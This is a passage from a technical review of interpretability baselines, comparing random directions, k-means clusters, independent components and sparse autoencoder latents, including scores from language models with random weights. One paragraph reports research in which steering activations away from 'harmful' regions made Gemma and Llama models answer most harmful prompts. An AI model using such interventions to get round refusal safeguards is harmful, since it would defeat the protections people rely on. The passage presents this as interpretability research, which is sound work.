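The average interpretability of principal components also depends on how many are counted. In preliminary tests on a feed-forward layer with 2,048 neurons, roughly the first 30 components tended to be highly interpretable, while the rest were no better than neurons. A sample of the first 50 would make the method look good, but a random sample of 50 would probably include at most one of those 30.

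### Evidence since 2023

The scores from Pythia-70M are now mainly of historical interest. The model was very small even for its time, and current models would write better descriptions and use them to make better predictions. More recent work has revised parts of the comparison, but it has mostly measured random directions in other ways.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that the 2023 study underrated independent components. Independent component analysis repeatedly adjusts a set of directions to make the activations along them as far from a normal distribution as possible. The standard software that the 2023 study used often fails to settle on a solution for language-model activations. On GPT-2 Small, Liu and Han got a usable solution for 2 of 12 layers with the plain method and for 10 with their improved version, which also accepts a solution when 5% of the components are still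 unstable.

They then drew 50 components at random from each of three language models and labelled them by hand. The annotators had high confidence in the label for 127 of the 150 (85%). They tested each label on new sentences that should or shouldn't activate the component, which is a stricter check than reading top examples. But they revised the label until it fitted, and they knew what kind of unit they were looking at. The exercise didn't include random directions, so it gives no baseline for the 85%.

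Liu and Han compared the distribution of activations along different kinds of direction. They used excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution and large when a few values are extreme. Across three models, excess kurtosis was close to 0 for random directions (32,768 per layer), clearly higher for latent directions from sparse autoencoders, and highest for independent components.

A simple calculation shows why random directions look so ordinary. Suppose a layer has $N$ independent features at right angles to one another, all with the same variance and an excess kurtosis of $\kappa$. Along a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, the excess kurtosis is

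$$\kappa\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i^4 \approx \frac{3\kappa}{N}.$$

With 768 features and $\kappa$ = 100, this is only about 0.4. Each feature is nearly always off and occasionally very strong, but a random direction adds up a little of every feature, so the distribution of the sum looks like a bell curve.

A direction whose activations follow a bell curve can still have a coherent top ten, as the cricket direction did. But no group of inputs stands clearly apart from the others, so there is no natural point at which the direction switches on. Kurtosis is only a weak guide to interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues report correlations of 0.15 to 0.24 between kurtosis and their interpretability scores. Liu and Han found that components with high kurtosis tend to respond to single tokens or short phrases, which are easy to recognise in a list of top examples, so part of the correlation may come from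 how easy a unit is to describe.

A search can also start from a random direction. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe such a search by Bills and colleagues in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 described a random direction and predicted its activations from the description. An optimiser then adjusted the direction to fit the predictions better, and the two steps repeated. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the procedure maximises this score, 0.718 probably overstates how easy these directions are to describe. The result still suggests that the layer has directions that are much easier to describe than its neurons, but not that a typical random direction is one of them, because the search could end far from where it started.

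### Ways of drawing a random direction

"Random" can mean several things, and the choice affects how meaningful the baseline looks.

| Draw | How to make it | What it keeps from the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Sample independent normal numbers and scale to length one | Nothing |
| Covariance-matched | Sample from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance and scale | How much the activations vary along each direction |
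| Mixture of real activations | Subtract one real activation vector from another and scale | The same, plus the location of actual inputs |

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared uniform directions, covariance-matched directions and mixtures of real activations in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. They moved activations along each type of direction and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Uniform directions had the least effect, and the other two types had about the same effect as each other.

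Their results for sparse autoencoders depended on the baseline. Every set of latent directions they tested affected the output more than uniform random directions did. Compared with covariance-matched directions, some sets had a larger effect and others a smaller one, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many latents were active at a time.

Lee and Heimersheim measured effects on the output, not interpretability, but how random directions are drawn also determines which inputs score highest on them. Suppose the activations in a layer with 768 dimensions have a variance of 400 along one direction and 1 along all the others. A typical uniform direction gets about a third of its variation from the dominant direction, while a typical covariance-matched direction gets more than 99% from it. A hundred covariance-matched directions would then rank the inputs in nearly the same order, or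 in reverse, and a rater would keep seeing much the same two sets of top examples. If one of those sets happened to have a theme, the baseline rate could be around 50% because of a single direction. This is a practical concern because language models often have a few coordinates with extreme values.

Mixtures of real activations can produce very clear themes. In the example of a thousand topics, suppose the topic centres are spread evenly over 768 dimensions. A researcher picks two contexts at random, one about cricket and one about tax law, and subtracts the tax law activation vector from the cricket one. Along this direction, the cricket contexts have activations of around 19, while every topic other than cricket and tax law has its centre below about 3.2. All 1,000 cricket contexts therefore rank above every other context, which makes the direction an almost perfect cricket detector. Topics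 in a real model overlap much more, so the separation would be less clean. Even so, this baseline mainly tests whether a method finds better directions than comparing two inputs does, which is a much harder test than beating directions drawn uniformly at random.

### Making a random direction fire rarely

A random direction is active on about half of all inputs if one counts every positive value, whereas a sparse autoencoder latent may be active on one in a thousand. Some of the difference in their scores could come from this alone. One can remove it by giving the random direction a threshold $b$ and setting everything below it to zero:

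$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}-b).$$

The threshold doesn't change the order of the inputs above it, so the top ten examples stay the same. But it changes which other inputs count as active. For the cricket direction, the effect is dramatic:

| Threshold | Active contexts, out of a million | Share about cricket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 28,000 | under 4% |
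| 3 | 1,800 | 41% |
| 3.5 | 200 | 80% |

In a detection test that samples evenly from the active contexts, the label "cricket" would be useless at a threshold of 0 and quite accurate at 3.5, even though neither the direction nor the label changes.

Evidence from real models is mixed. In the preliminary tests on Pythia-70M, adding a threshold to random directions did not noticeably improve their scores. Half of the fragments in that test were top fragments, which are active with or without a threshold. The other half were random fragments that had to contain some activation, and the threshold made these more like the top fragments and harder to tell apart from them. Cunningham and colleagues similarly limited how many principal or independent components could be active at once, matching the number in a sparse autoencoder. This closed at most a small part of the gap.

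Thresholded random directions do better in newer tests. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with encoders frozen at random values, so random directions determined when each latent was active. About 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

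## How often k-means clusters look interpretable

K-means uses more information than a random draw, because it groups similar activation vectors. But it doesn't use any information about what the network does with those vectors. If its clusters look as interpretable as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, then either clustering can find features with little computation or it is easy for a cluster or latent to look interpretable.

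### A dictionary with one active entry

K-means tries to place $K$ centroids so that the activation vectors lie as close as possible to their nearest one. It minimises

$$\sum_i \|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{c}_{k(i)}\|^2 ,$$

where $k(i)$ is the cluster of input $i$. Each round of reassigning vectors and recomputing means lowers this sum or leaves it unchanged. The algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, so different starting points may give different clusters.

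A k-means reconstruction has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}$. The columns of $W^{\text{dec}}$ are the centroids, and $\mathbf{z}$ has a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) and *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) both treat k-means as this kind of dictionary. Principal component analysis is at the other extreme, with nearly every entry of $\mathbf{z}$ active on every input.

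When each input is assigned to only one cluster, that cluster has to cover everything about the input. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) discusses a colour word whose activation vector also carries the language of the sentence and the word's grammatical role. A coarse clustering groups such words by colour, and finer ones split each colour by language and then by role. With ten colours, five languages and four roles, a full split needs 200 clusters, while a sparse autoencoder could in principle use 19 latents and activate three at a time. No cluster in the full split stands for "red" or "French" alone. A property that is always weaker than others in the same vector may never get a cluster of its own.

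### Cluster members and top examples

A cluster's members are the inputs closer to its centroid than to any other centroid. They are not necessarily the inputs with the highest activation along the centroid's direction.

Suppose one cluster has its centroid at (2, 0) and another at (6, 2). The first centroid's direction is (1, 0). Along this direction, members of the first cluster have activations of about 2 and members of the second have activations of about 6, so the top ten examples for the first centroid would all come from the second cluster. Scaling every activation vector to length one prevents this. The clusters then lie around (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.32), and the first cluster's members have the highest activations along (1, 0).

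Raters who read the inputs nearest a centroid are judging a group of inputs. Ranking inputs by their dot product with the centroid and reading the top ones instead tests a direction. A random sample of the cluster's members differs from both because it includes inputs near the cluster's edge.

### Clusters in image classifiers

To compare centroids with other directions, Klindt and colleagues took the five images with the highest dot product for each direction and averaged the similarity between pairs. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a separate image network.

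To validate LPIPS, they gave it the two-image task from the study by Zimmermann and colleagues. LPIPS picked whichever of the two new images was closer to any of the nine strongly activating ones. Its agreement with people's picks reached an AUC of 0.71 (guessing gives 0.5) in the early layers of a ResNet-50 and was worse in later layers. They therefore did the main comparison on an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. The people had judged single neurons, so the validation doesn't cover centroids.

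K-means with 256 clusters, the same as the number of neurons in the layer, scored higher on average than the neurons, principal components, independent components and non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each vector by adding up non-negative parts. K-means also beat the best of several sparse autoencoders, scoring −0.0159 compared with −0.0188 (higher is better, but the units are arbitrary). Using 128 or 512 clusters made little difference. The autoencoders were small and trained on only 50,000 activation vectors, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

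The score may also favour k-means, because k-means groups images with similar features in one network and LPIPS measures similarity using another network's features. Early layers of image networks respond to simple properties such as colours and edges, so both networks may treat the same images as similar. In a separate version of the two-image task, the centroids' advantage over neurons was largest when average colour decided which images were similar, and smallest when the image's category did.

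Two further results suggest that clustering easily produces coherent groups of images. Klindt and colleagues split the neurons into a more interpretable and a less interpretable half and clustered each separately, and the centroids from both halves scored about equally well. Centroids also scored higher than neurons in an untrained version of the network, though training shifted what the images in a group had in common from low-level properties such as colour towards the image's category.

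They also applied the method to recordings from 449 sites in the visual cortex of macaques, where centroids again came out ahead of single sites. In human brain scans, clusters matched better across people and scanning sessions than single voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) did. This consistency is stronger evidence than a coherent set of images, but a centroid averages many voxels, which reduces noise and could by itself improve the match.

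In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cut images of one class, such as police vans, into segments and used k-means to cluster the segments by their activations in the classifier Inception-V3. Thirty participants then tried to find the odd one out among six images. They succeeded 99% of the time for the clusters and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand, compared with 17% for guessing. When asked whether four segments from a cluster or four random segments from the same class were more meaningful, they chose the cluster 95.6% of the time.

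These are among the highest figures for any kind of unit, but the procedure helped to raise them. Ghorbani and colleagues removed the segments farthest from each centroid before showing anyone the clusters, and a group of wheels or police logos is easy to recognise. Participants agreed less on what the clusters meant. On average, 56% described a cluster with its most commonly chosen word or a synonym.

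### Clusters in language models

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) clustered about 210,000 words from news articles by their activation vectors. It used Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the sum that k-means minimises. Three annotators looked at a random 279 of the 1,000 clusters in the final layer and found 243 (87%) meaningful.

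The annotators judged a cluster's members rather than only its top ten or so examples, which makes the 87% figure more impressive. But they accepted any shared property, including a common prefix or a capital letter, and saw no random groups for comparison. In 229 of the 1,000 clusters, at least 90% of the words had the same pattern of capitals, which makes a group coherent but isn't much of a discovery.

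In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) started from k-means centroids in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and refined them into regions that also describe how activations vary around each centre. Annotators and a language model labelled regions from 25 typical contexts and rarely chose the option "no pattern". Gemma's regions mostly corresponded to particular words, especially when there were many regions, while Llama's mostly corresponded to broader themes such as films or emotions.

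They also split 50 activation vectors for each method into parts and measured what share of the total size came from interpretable parts. The average was 96% for regions and 29% for sparse autoencoders, but the criteria differed. A region contributes only a centroid and an offset, and the centroid's label has to describe contexts like the one in question, whereas an autoencoder contributes many latents, each of which needs a description that fits that particular context.

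The most direct comparison between k-means clusters and latents is a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. The experimenter took activations from the residual stream at layer 20, subtracted the mean, scaled them to length one, and sorted them into 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two five times to get 2,048 clusters. The first 64 already included recognisable groups such as adjectives, place names and biomedical terms.

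A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared two sets of 20 short texts with one token marked in each. One set held the 20 texts nearest a single centroid, and the other was a decoy with one text from each of 20 other clusters. The judge identified the real set about 97% of the time for clusters and about 79% of the time for latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer. Guessing would score 50%. After correcting for guessing, the estimated share of trials in which the judge could tell the sets apart is about 94% for clusters and 58% for latents. With 500 trials per condition, this gap is too large to be due to chance.

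### Twenty texts out of 161,000, or out of 39

The experimenter points to a likely cause of the gap, which is that the 20 texts came from very different numbers of candidates.

| Units | Average candidates per unit | Share that the 20 texts make up |
|---|---|---|
| 64 clusters | 161,000 | 0.012% |
| 2,048 clusters | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| 65,536 latents | 39 | 51% |

A typical cluster had thousands of members, and the judge saw only the most representative ones. For a typical latent, the judge saw half of all the examples that had activated it, including weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, accuracy for latents was 14 points lower across the whole activation range than in its top tenth. A similar drop could account for much of the gap between 97% for clusters and 79% for latents.

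Matching the latents to the 64 clusters by adding data would take about 10 billion candidate activations. Matching the clusters to the latents would take very little compute, since it only requires drawing 39 members of each cluster at random, keeping the 20 nearest the centroid, and running the same test. If accuracy stayed near 97%, the clusters would really be more coherent than the latents. The current experiment shows that the centres of clusters are coherent, but it doesn't show which kind of unit is more interpretable.

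The decoys also make the task easy. If the real set has the word "in" marked 20 times and the decoy has 20 different words marked, the judge can pick the real set without knowing what the cluster means. Decoys from neighbouring clusters would be much harder to rule out. The experiment also didn't include random directions, which might do well too. In the earlier example of a random direction through a thousand topics, about 19 of the top 20 contexts are about cricket, so a judge could almost always distinguish them from a mixed set.

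### The circularity objection

K-means groups similar vectors, and similar vectors tend to come from similar inputs, so the members of a cluster usually have something in common. A coherent cluster confirms that the layer places similar inputs near one another, but it isn't evidence that the network divides its inputs into these groups.

K-means also returns clusters when the data have none. If the data follow a single bell curve and $K$ is 2, it splits the curve in the middle and puts the centroids about 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the mean. This explains 64% of the variance, and each half is more uniform than the whole, but the data have no gap at the cut.

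The same caution applies to high reconstruction scores. In an informal comparison on Pythia-70M, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance in the activations. This was about as much as basic sparse autoencoders explain, but less than better ones, which often exceed 90%. A quick look at top examples suggested that the clusters were monosemantic, but there was no count of how many were and no baseline.

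How surprising 72% is depends on the shape of the data. For normally distributed noise spread evenly over $N$ dimensions, information theory limits the share that $K$ clusters can explain to

$$1-K^{-2/N},$$

which is about 4% for 16,384 clusters in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions. The activations are clearly not like that. But suppose 80% of the variance lay along a single direction, with a bell curve along it. Cutting that direction into just eight slices would explain 77% of the total variance, still without any real groups. The appropriate baseline is therefore k-means on random vectors with the same covariance as the activations.

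A simple baseline for interpretability would be to choose random activation vectors as centres and assign every input to the nearest one. Out of many thousands of inputs, the 20 nearest a random centre should also be similar to one another. If a judge found these sets nearly as coherent as those from k-means clusters, little of the clusters' coherence would be due to k-means.

Rumbelow's method, Exemplar Partitioning, comes close to that baseline. It processes activations one by one. If a new vector lies within a set distance of an existing centre, called an exemplar, it joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar. Exemplars never move, so their positions depend heavily on the order in which the data arrive. Rumbelow avoided moving averages partly because a mean may be unlike any vector the model produces, and partly because some regions drifted towards the overall mean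 and absorbed most of the data.

The resulting regions did well at detecting 500 concepts in text from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to select the best region and then tested it on 72 others.

| Detector | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on labelled activations | 0.946 |
| Best of 5,796 regions, using the region's mean | 0.937 |
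| Classifier that sees only which words occur | 0.931 |
| Best of 16,384 autoencoder latents | 0.911 |
| Best of 5,796 regions, using the exemplar | 0.832 |

The concepts came from descriptions of autoencoder latents, which should, if anything, have favoured the latents. Regions still scored higher than the latents, but so did a classifier that uses no activations. A high score on this benchmark mostly requires detecting which words are in the text. Even single, unoptimised exemplars scored far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, though using labelled examples to pick the best of thousands raises the score of any set of candidates.

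### Whether the network uses the groups

The Qwen experimenter also changed the network's activations in two examples. In the first, the prompt ended with "import java", the start of a Java import statement. When the experimenter replaced the last token's activation vector with one pointing towards the centroid of a cluster for "org", the model continued with a package name from the "org" family. In the second, the prompt ended mid-sentence with "was". When the replacement vector came from a cluster for full stops, the model began a new sentence.

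These examples show that a centroid can substitute for a real activation vector. This is some evidence that the centroid has a causal effect, but it is a weak test of whether the clustering groups vectors in a meaningful way. The vector at the last token contains much of what the model needs to predict the next token. The average of many vectors taken at "org" should resemble each of them, so the model continues as if it had read "org". Any single vector from that cluster might have had the same effect. Two examples are also too few to estimate a success rate, and the experimenter doesn't report a comparison with a random vector.

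A better test would replace an activation vector with another from the same cluster, then with one equally far from the original but in a different cluster, and compare how much the network's output changes. If the network uses the clusters as categories, the vector from the different cluster should change the output more. If only distance matters, the boundaries come from k-means rather than from the network.

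Another approach is to replace each activation vector with its cluster's representative and test what the model can still do. Rumbelow did this at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with a coarse partition of 203 regions, keeping only the region's direction and the strength of the activation along it. The result scored 0.52 on a measure of next-token prediction where 1 means no loss. The regions offered little control over specific facts, scoring 0.06 on a test of changing one chosen fact about an entity.

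Shafran and colleagues got better results with more regions and a learned selection of which parts to change. In Gemma, using centroids alone, they changed the model's answers about an entity's continent, language or country with 86%, 64% and 59% accuracy, almost the same as with the full method. Sparse autoencoder latents reached 72%, 59% and 56%. But when they tried to change which position in a multiple-choice list the model pointed to, leaving out the variation within regions cut accuracy from 80% to 39%. The network evidently uses differences within a region that a label for the whole region can't capture.

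Rumbelow's work on refusal shows the same gap between coherence and use, since how well a region separated harmful from benign prompts was a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. At the layers with the clearest separation in instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama, 99% to 100% of harmful prompts fell into regions with no benign prompts. Moving activations from the harmful regions towards the benign ones at layer 14 made the models answer 28 and 29 of 32 harmful prompts, while removing an equal number of random directions had no such effect, so the regions do capture something that matters for refusal. But at layer 18 of Gemma, where the separation was clearest, the same change worked for only 22% of prompts. Gemma also answered 34 harmful prompts without any intervention, and 32 of these were in regions with no benign prompts.

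A network can be trained to depend on the groups. Tamkin (2023), in *Codebook Features*, fine-tuned networks so that each layer's output had to be a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, so later layers had no other information to use. Performance fell only modestly. Clusters found after training are not guaranteed to affect what the network computes.

### The missing controls

The Qwen experiment's most important missing control is clustering the raw token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before any layer processes the text. *Tired of Topic Models?* (2020) gets good topics by clustering pretrained word embeddings, using information about the documents to weight the clustering and rerank each topic's top words. The 20 layers before layer 20 may therefore contribute little to the clusters of nouns, place names or drug codes found there.

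Dalvi and colleagues provide some evidence for this by comparing clusters at each layer of BERT with existing word lists. Matches with two lists based on meaning were most common in the embedding and lower layers and declined after the middle layers. Clusters for family relations and for directions in space were present before the network had used much context. Embeddings are also trained, so this control doesn't remove everything the model has learned, but it does separate what the model has learned about single words from what it computes from the surrounding text.

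As a control based on the text alone, Rumbelow ran k-means on counts of words and word pairs, with about as many clusters as the models had regions. Only 27% of harmful prompts fell into wholly harmful clusters, so shared vocabulary can't explain most of the separation in the tuned models. A similar control for the image results would be to cluster the images by average colour. Networks with random weights provide another comparison.

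Three clusters in the Qwen experiment are harder to explain by token embeddings. All three consisted of the word "in", but one covered "in" after a verb, another "in" in medical texts, and the third "in" at the start of a sentence. Apart from differences in spelling, such as a capital letter, every "in" has the same embedding, so information about the surrounding text must have come from the layers after the embedding.

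The division into three may still be an artefact. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) finds that k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, which suits language badly because a few words are far more common than the rest. K-means therefore tends to split a frequent word's uses into several clusters, whether or not they form separate groups. The activations contain information about the context of each "in", but the number of clusters doesn't show that the model represents three distinct kinds.

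## Interpretability scores in networks with random weights

Some of the meaning that raters find in a unit could come from the text rather than from what the network has learned. One way to measure how much is to repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights. Ye and colleagues found that neurons with random weights scored 0.03 to 0.10 below trained ones. Klindt and colleagues found that k-means centroids looked more coherent than neurons even in an untrained image network.

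In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder latents from language models with trained and random weights. Latents from the random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

### Five versions of each model

The experiments used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model came in five versions.

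| Version | Layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random | Trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | Trained | New random noise at every occurrence |

In the re-randomised versions, the random numbers in each weight matrix had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Training changes the size of the weights, which affects how much each layer adds to the residual stream. With the sizes matched, a difference from the trained model is more likely to come from what the weights have learned.

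The control has trained layers, but a word such as "cat" gets a different vector each time it appears, so the activations carry no information about which words are in the text. No description of the text should predict them, so Heap and colleagues expected scores at chance level.

They trained a separate autoencoder for each version and layer, on 100 million tokens of web text. Each had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions and kept only the 32 largest activations on each token. They covered every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. They drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B described these latents and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The score is an AUC, so random guessing gives 0.5.

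### The scores

The trained model and the three random versions had similar scores, while the control stayed near chance. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Results were similar for detection, which is scored on whole texts.

Heap and colleagues also list exact fuzzing scores for two latents from each of eight layers in the largest model. Averaged over the earlier and later layers, they are:

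| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Layers 0 to 12 | Layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Re-randomised throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Each average covers only eight latents, so a difference of less than about 0.1 could easily be due to chance. Across all layers, the trained latents average 0.85 and the random versions 0.84 to 0.87. But the trained latents score highest in the early layers and lowest of the four in the later ones. This decline is probably real, since Heap and colleagues also saw it in the results for all 100 latents.

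The similarity between trained and random versions held up when some of the autoencoders were trained on ten times as much text, and when the number of latents and the limit on how many could be active were varied. In one test on Pythia-1B, the autoencoder had only twice as many latents as dimensions and could use just four per token. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its latents got similar interpretability scores. Scores did fall sharply in later layers for an autoencoder trained on only a million tokens. They can therefore be used to detect a badly undertrained autoencoder, but they are a poor guide to how much of the activations an autoencoder captures.

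The random versions are also closer to the trained model than to the control on reconstruction measures, such as the share of variance explained. Another common measure is how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. It can't be used here, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

### Why a random network has describable latents

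Words remain distinguishable inside a network with random weights, even though it has learned nothing about their meaning. Every occurrence of a token starts with the same embedding, and the layers only add to it. What they add depends partly on the surrounding text, but with random weights this contribution from the context is mostly noise that varies from passage to passage.

A token can remain recognisable even if the random contribution from its context is large. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions, and each activation vector is the sum of a token's embedding and a random contribution from the context, both with length 1. Two occurrences of the same token then have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. For two different tokens, the similarity is about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.044. The similarity for the same token is therefore more than 11 standard deviations higher, although half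 of each vector's squared length is noise.

An autoencoder can use this by giving a common token its own latent, which an automated explainer can then describe correctly. In the last layer tested of one re-randomised model, a latent that responded to the ampersand was described by the explainer as "the ampersand symbol (&)" and scored 1.00. Four layers earlier, in the model that was random throughout, a latent for the word "vegetables" scored 0.96.

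Latents from the re-randomised models scored 0.87 on average, whether or not the models kept their trained embeddings. Trained embeddings place related words near one another, so keeping them should have raised the scores if the scores depended on groups of related words. Giving each token its own fixed vector seems to be enough for scores this high, and the control lacks these fixed vectors.

Some of the high scores come from less tidy latents. One latent from the step-0 model scored 0.92 with a description that lists "ived", "ordered" and "honor", even though all five of the top examples shown for it contain "Sant", as in "Santorini". It probably responds most strongly to "Sant" and more weakly to several unrelated tokens. Another latent scored 0.98 with a description that covers the year 2009, "governor", "achieved" and the ending "-ceiver". These latents look polysemantic, but a judge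 can still do well with a description that lists unrelated items.

### Token entropy

If latents in random networks mostly respond to single tokens, it should be possible to tell them apart from more abstract ones by counting tokens. Heap and colleagues do this with an entropy. They take the examples that activate a latent most, add up its activation on each token in the vocabulary, and divide by the total to get shares $p_v$. The entropy is

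$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v .$$

The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, and $\log m$ if it is spread evenly over $m$ tokens. A latent for funerals that is active on "funeral", "memorial", "mourning" and "burial" would have a higher entropy than a latent for the word "funeral" alone. The published values appear to be rescaled, since even the control latents, which respond to all kinds of tokens, average only a little over 0.5.

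For the latents in the table above, the entropies are:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Layers 0 to 12 | Layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised throughout | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the early layers, the trained latents are about as tied to single tokens as the random ones. In the later layers the two groups don't overlap, with the eight trained latents ranging from 0.41 to 0.74 and the 24 random ones from 0 to 0.16. In the larger samples, too, entropy rises through the layers of trained models but not of random ones.

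Entropy alone can't identify learned features, because the control latents have high entropy too. A latent with no theme spreads over many tokens, as an abstract one does. The trained model differs in that some of its latents combine high entropy with a high score. Four of its 16 listed latents have an entropy above 0.4 and an AUC above 0.8, including one for words about death and funerals and one for numbers like those in street addresses. None of the 64 latents from the other four versions does. These cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, but Heap and colleagues describe the same pattern in the full samples. Latents that respond to more tokens get lower scores in random networks, but this relationship is weaker in trained networks, where some latents respond to varied tokens and still score well.

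The trained latents' lower scores in later layers may be due more to the explainer than to the latents. All five top examples for one latent at layer 28 mention the company Procter & Gamble, by its full name or its founders' names. The explainer described the latent as responding to fragments of words, often function words, prefixes and suffixes, and the latent scored 0.71. A person would probably find this latent easy to label and more interesting than the ampersand, which got a perfect score. An explainer given texts with a word fragment marked in each can easily miss what the texts are about.

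Entropy also doesn't always show whether a latent requires the network to use context. A latent that responds to "bank" only in passages about rivers does require it, but has an entropy of 0, the same as a latent that responds to every "bank". Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and note that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly.

### Sparse structure without training

Token identity explains why the latents are easy to describe, but it doesn't fully explain why an autoencoder can rebuild a random network's activations from so few of them. Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. The inputs may already consist of sparse features in superposition, which random layers preserve, or random layers may create or strengthen this structure.

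Preservation is easy to show for a layer that only multiplies by a matrix. Suppose each input is a sum of sparse features plus a little noise, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are close to zero and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

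The output depends on the same sparse features, whose directions are now the columns of $WD$. Unless $W$ maps some directions close together, an autoencoder is as likely to find the features after the layer as before it.

This argument doesn't cover nonlinear layers, so Heap and colleagues tried an example. They generated points from three sparse features in a plane. The points formed arms along the features' directions, because usually only one feature was large at a time. After the points passed through a random two-layer network with a ReLU, the arms were still visible and seemed clearer, with fewer points between them.

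A larger test used toy data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. With a suitable sparsity penalty, an autoencoder recovered the true feature directions almost perfectly. As expected, it could represent this data much more sparsely than normally distributed noise with the same mean and standard deviation, for the same share of variance explained. But when both datasets first went through a random two-layer network, most of the difference disappeared. The outputs were fairly sparse for both, which suggests that random networks can produce sparse-looking activations from noise.

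GloVe vectors, a standard set of pretrained word embeddings, were also easier to represent sparsely than noise, but by a smaller margin than the toy data were. Passing them through a random network made both the vectors and the noise easier to represent sparsely. Heap and colleagues ran this test only once, and they leave open which explanation matters more for transformers.

Sparse structure that a layer creates from noise could improve reconstruction, but it can't by itself produce a high interpretability score. An explainer can describe a latent well only if the latent's activations are related to the text. The control's autoencoders also return latents with top examples, but the descriptions of those latents are useless. One of them, "punctuation marks, function words, and determiners that provide grammatical structure", scored 0.44. The toy models are therefore more relevant to the similar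 reconstruction results than to the similar interpretability scores.

### A one-layer transformer with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar comparison in *Towards Monosemanticity* two years earlier. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable kind of text, such as computer code, and the team couldn't interpret them convincingly. They concluded that training had given the original model richer structure than the text alone provides.

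Their scores partly support this. Human raters scored the trained model higher, but when the language model Claude predicted activations from descriptions, latents from the shuffled model had the higher median score. Heap and colleagues' main finding had therefore already appeared in 2023, in a much smaller model and with a different scoring method.

Bricken and colleagues separated out the latents they called "single token", whose activation peaked on the same token in all 20 of their strongest examples. The shuffled model had more of these latents, and they were purer, responding to the same token even when only weakly active. This made them very easy to score. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained model scored higher, while those from the shuffled model scored about as low as the model's polysemantic neurons. The shuffled model's high median came from its single-token latents.

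The human ratings also make the difference look somewhat larger than it is. Some of the 14 points on the scale are for effects on the output that fit the interpretation. Latents in a shuffled model can get those points only by luck, because their effects are random. Even a perfectly clear latent for "nature" in that model would score at most about 11. Still, the shuffled model's ratings had a cluster at 0, which means the rater could make no sense of many of its latents.

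In a separate test of effects on the output alone, Claude read a latent's description and judged which words the latent would make more likely, choosing between real and random ones. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained latents, 53% for neurons and 50% (chance) for the shuffled model. The shuffled model's result follows from how the researchers built it. The 74% is informative because the autoencoder has no access to the later weights. If a description based mainly on a latent's inputs also predicts its effect on the output, the agreement must come from the trained weights rather than from patterns in the text.

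### Chess and Othello

Random and trained networks look very different when the researcher tests for something the network has to work out. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers that had learned to predict the next move in written records of chess or Othello games. The records list only the moves, so the network has to combine many earlier moves to work out which piece is on a square. Earlier studies had shown that these networks do so.

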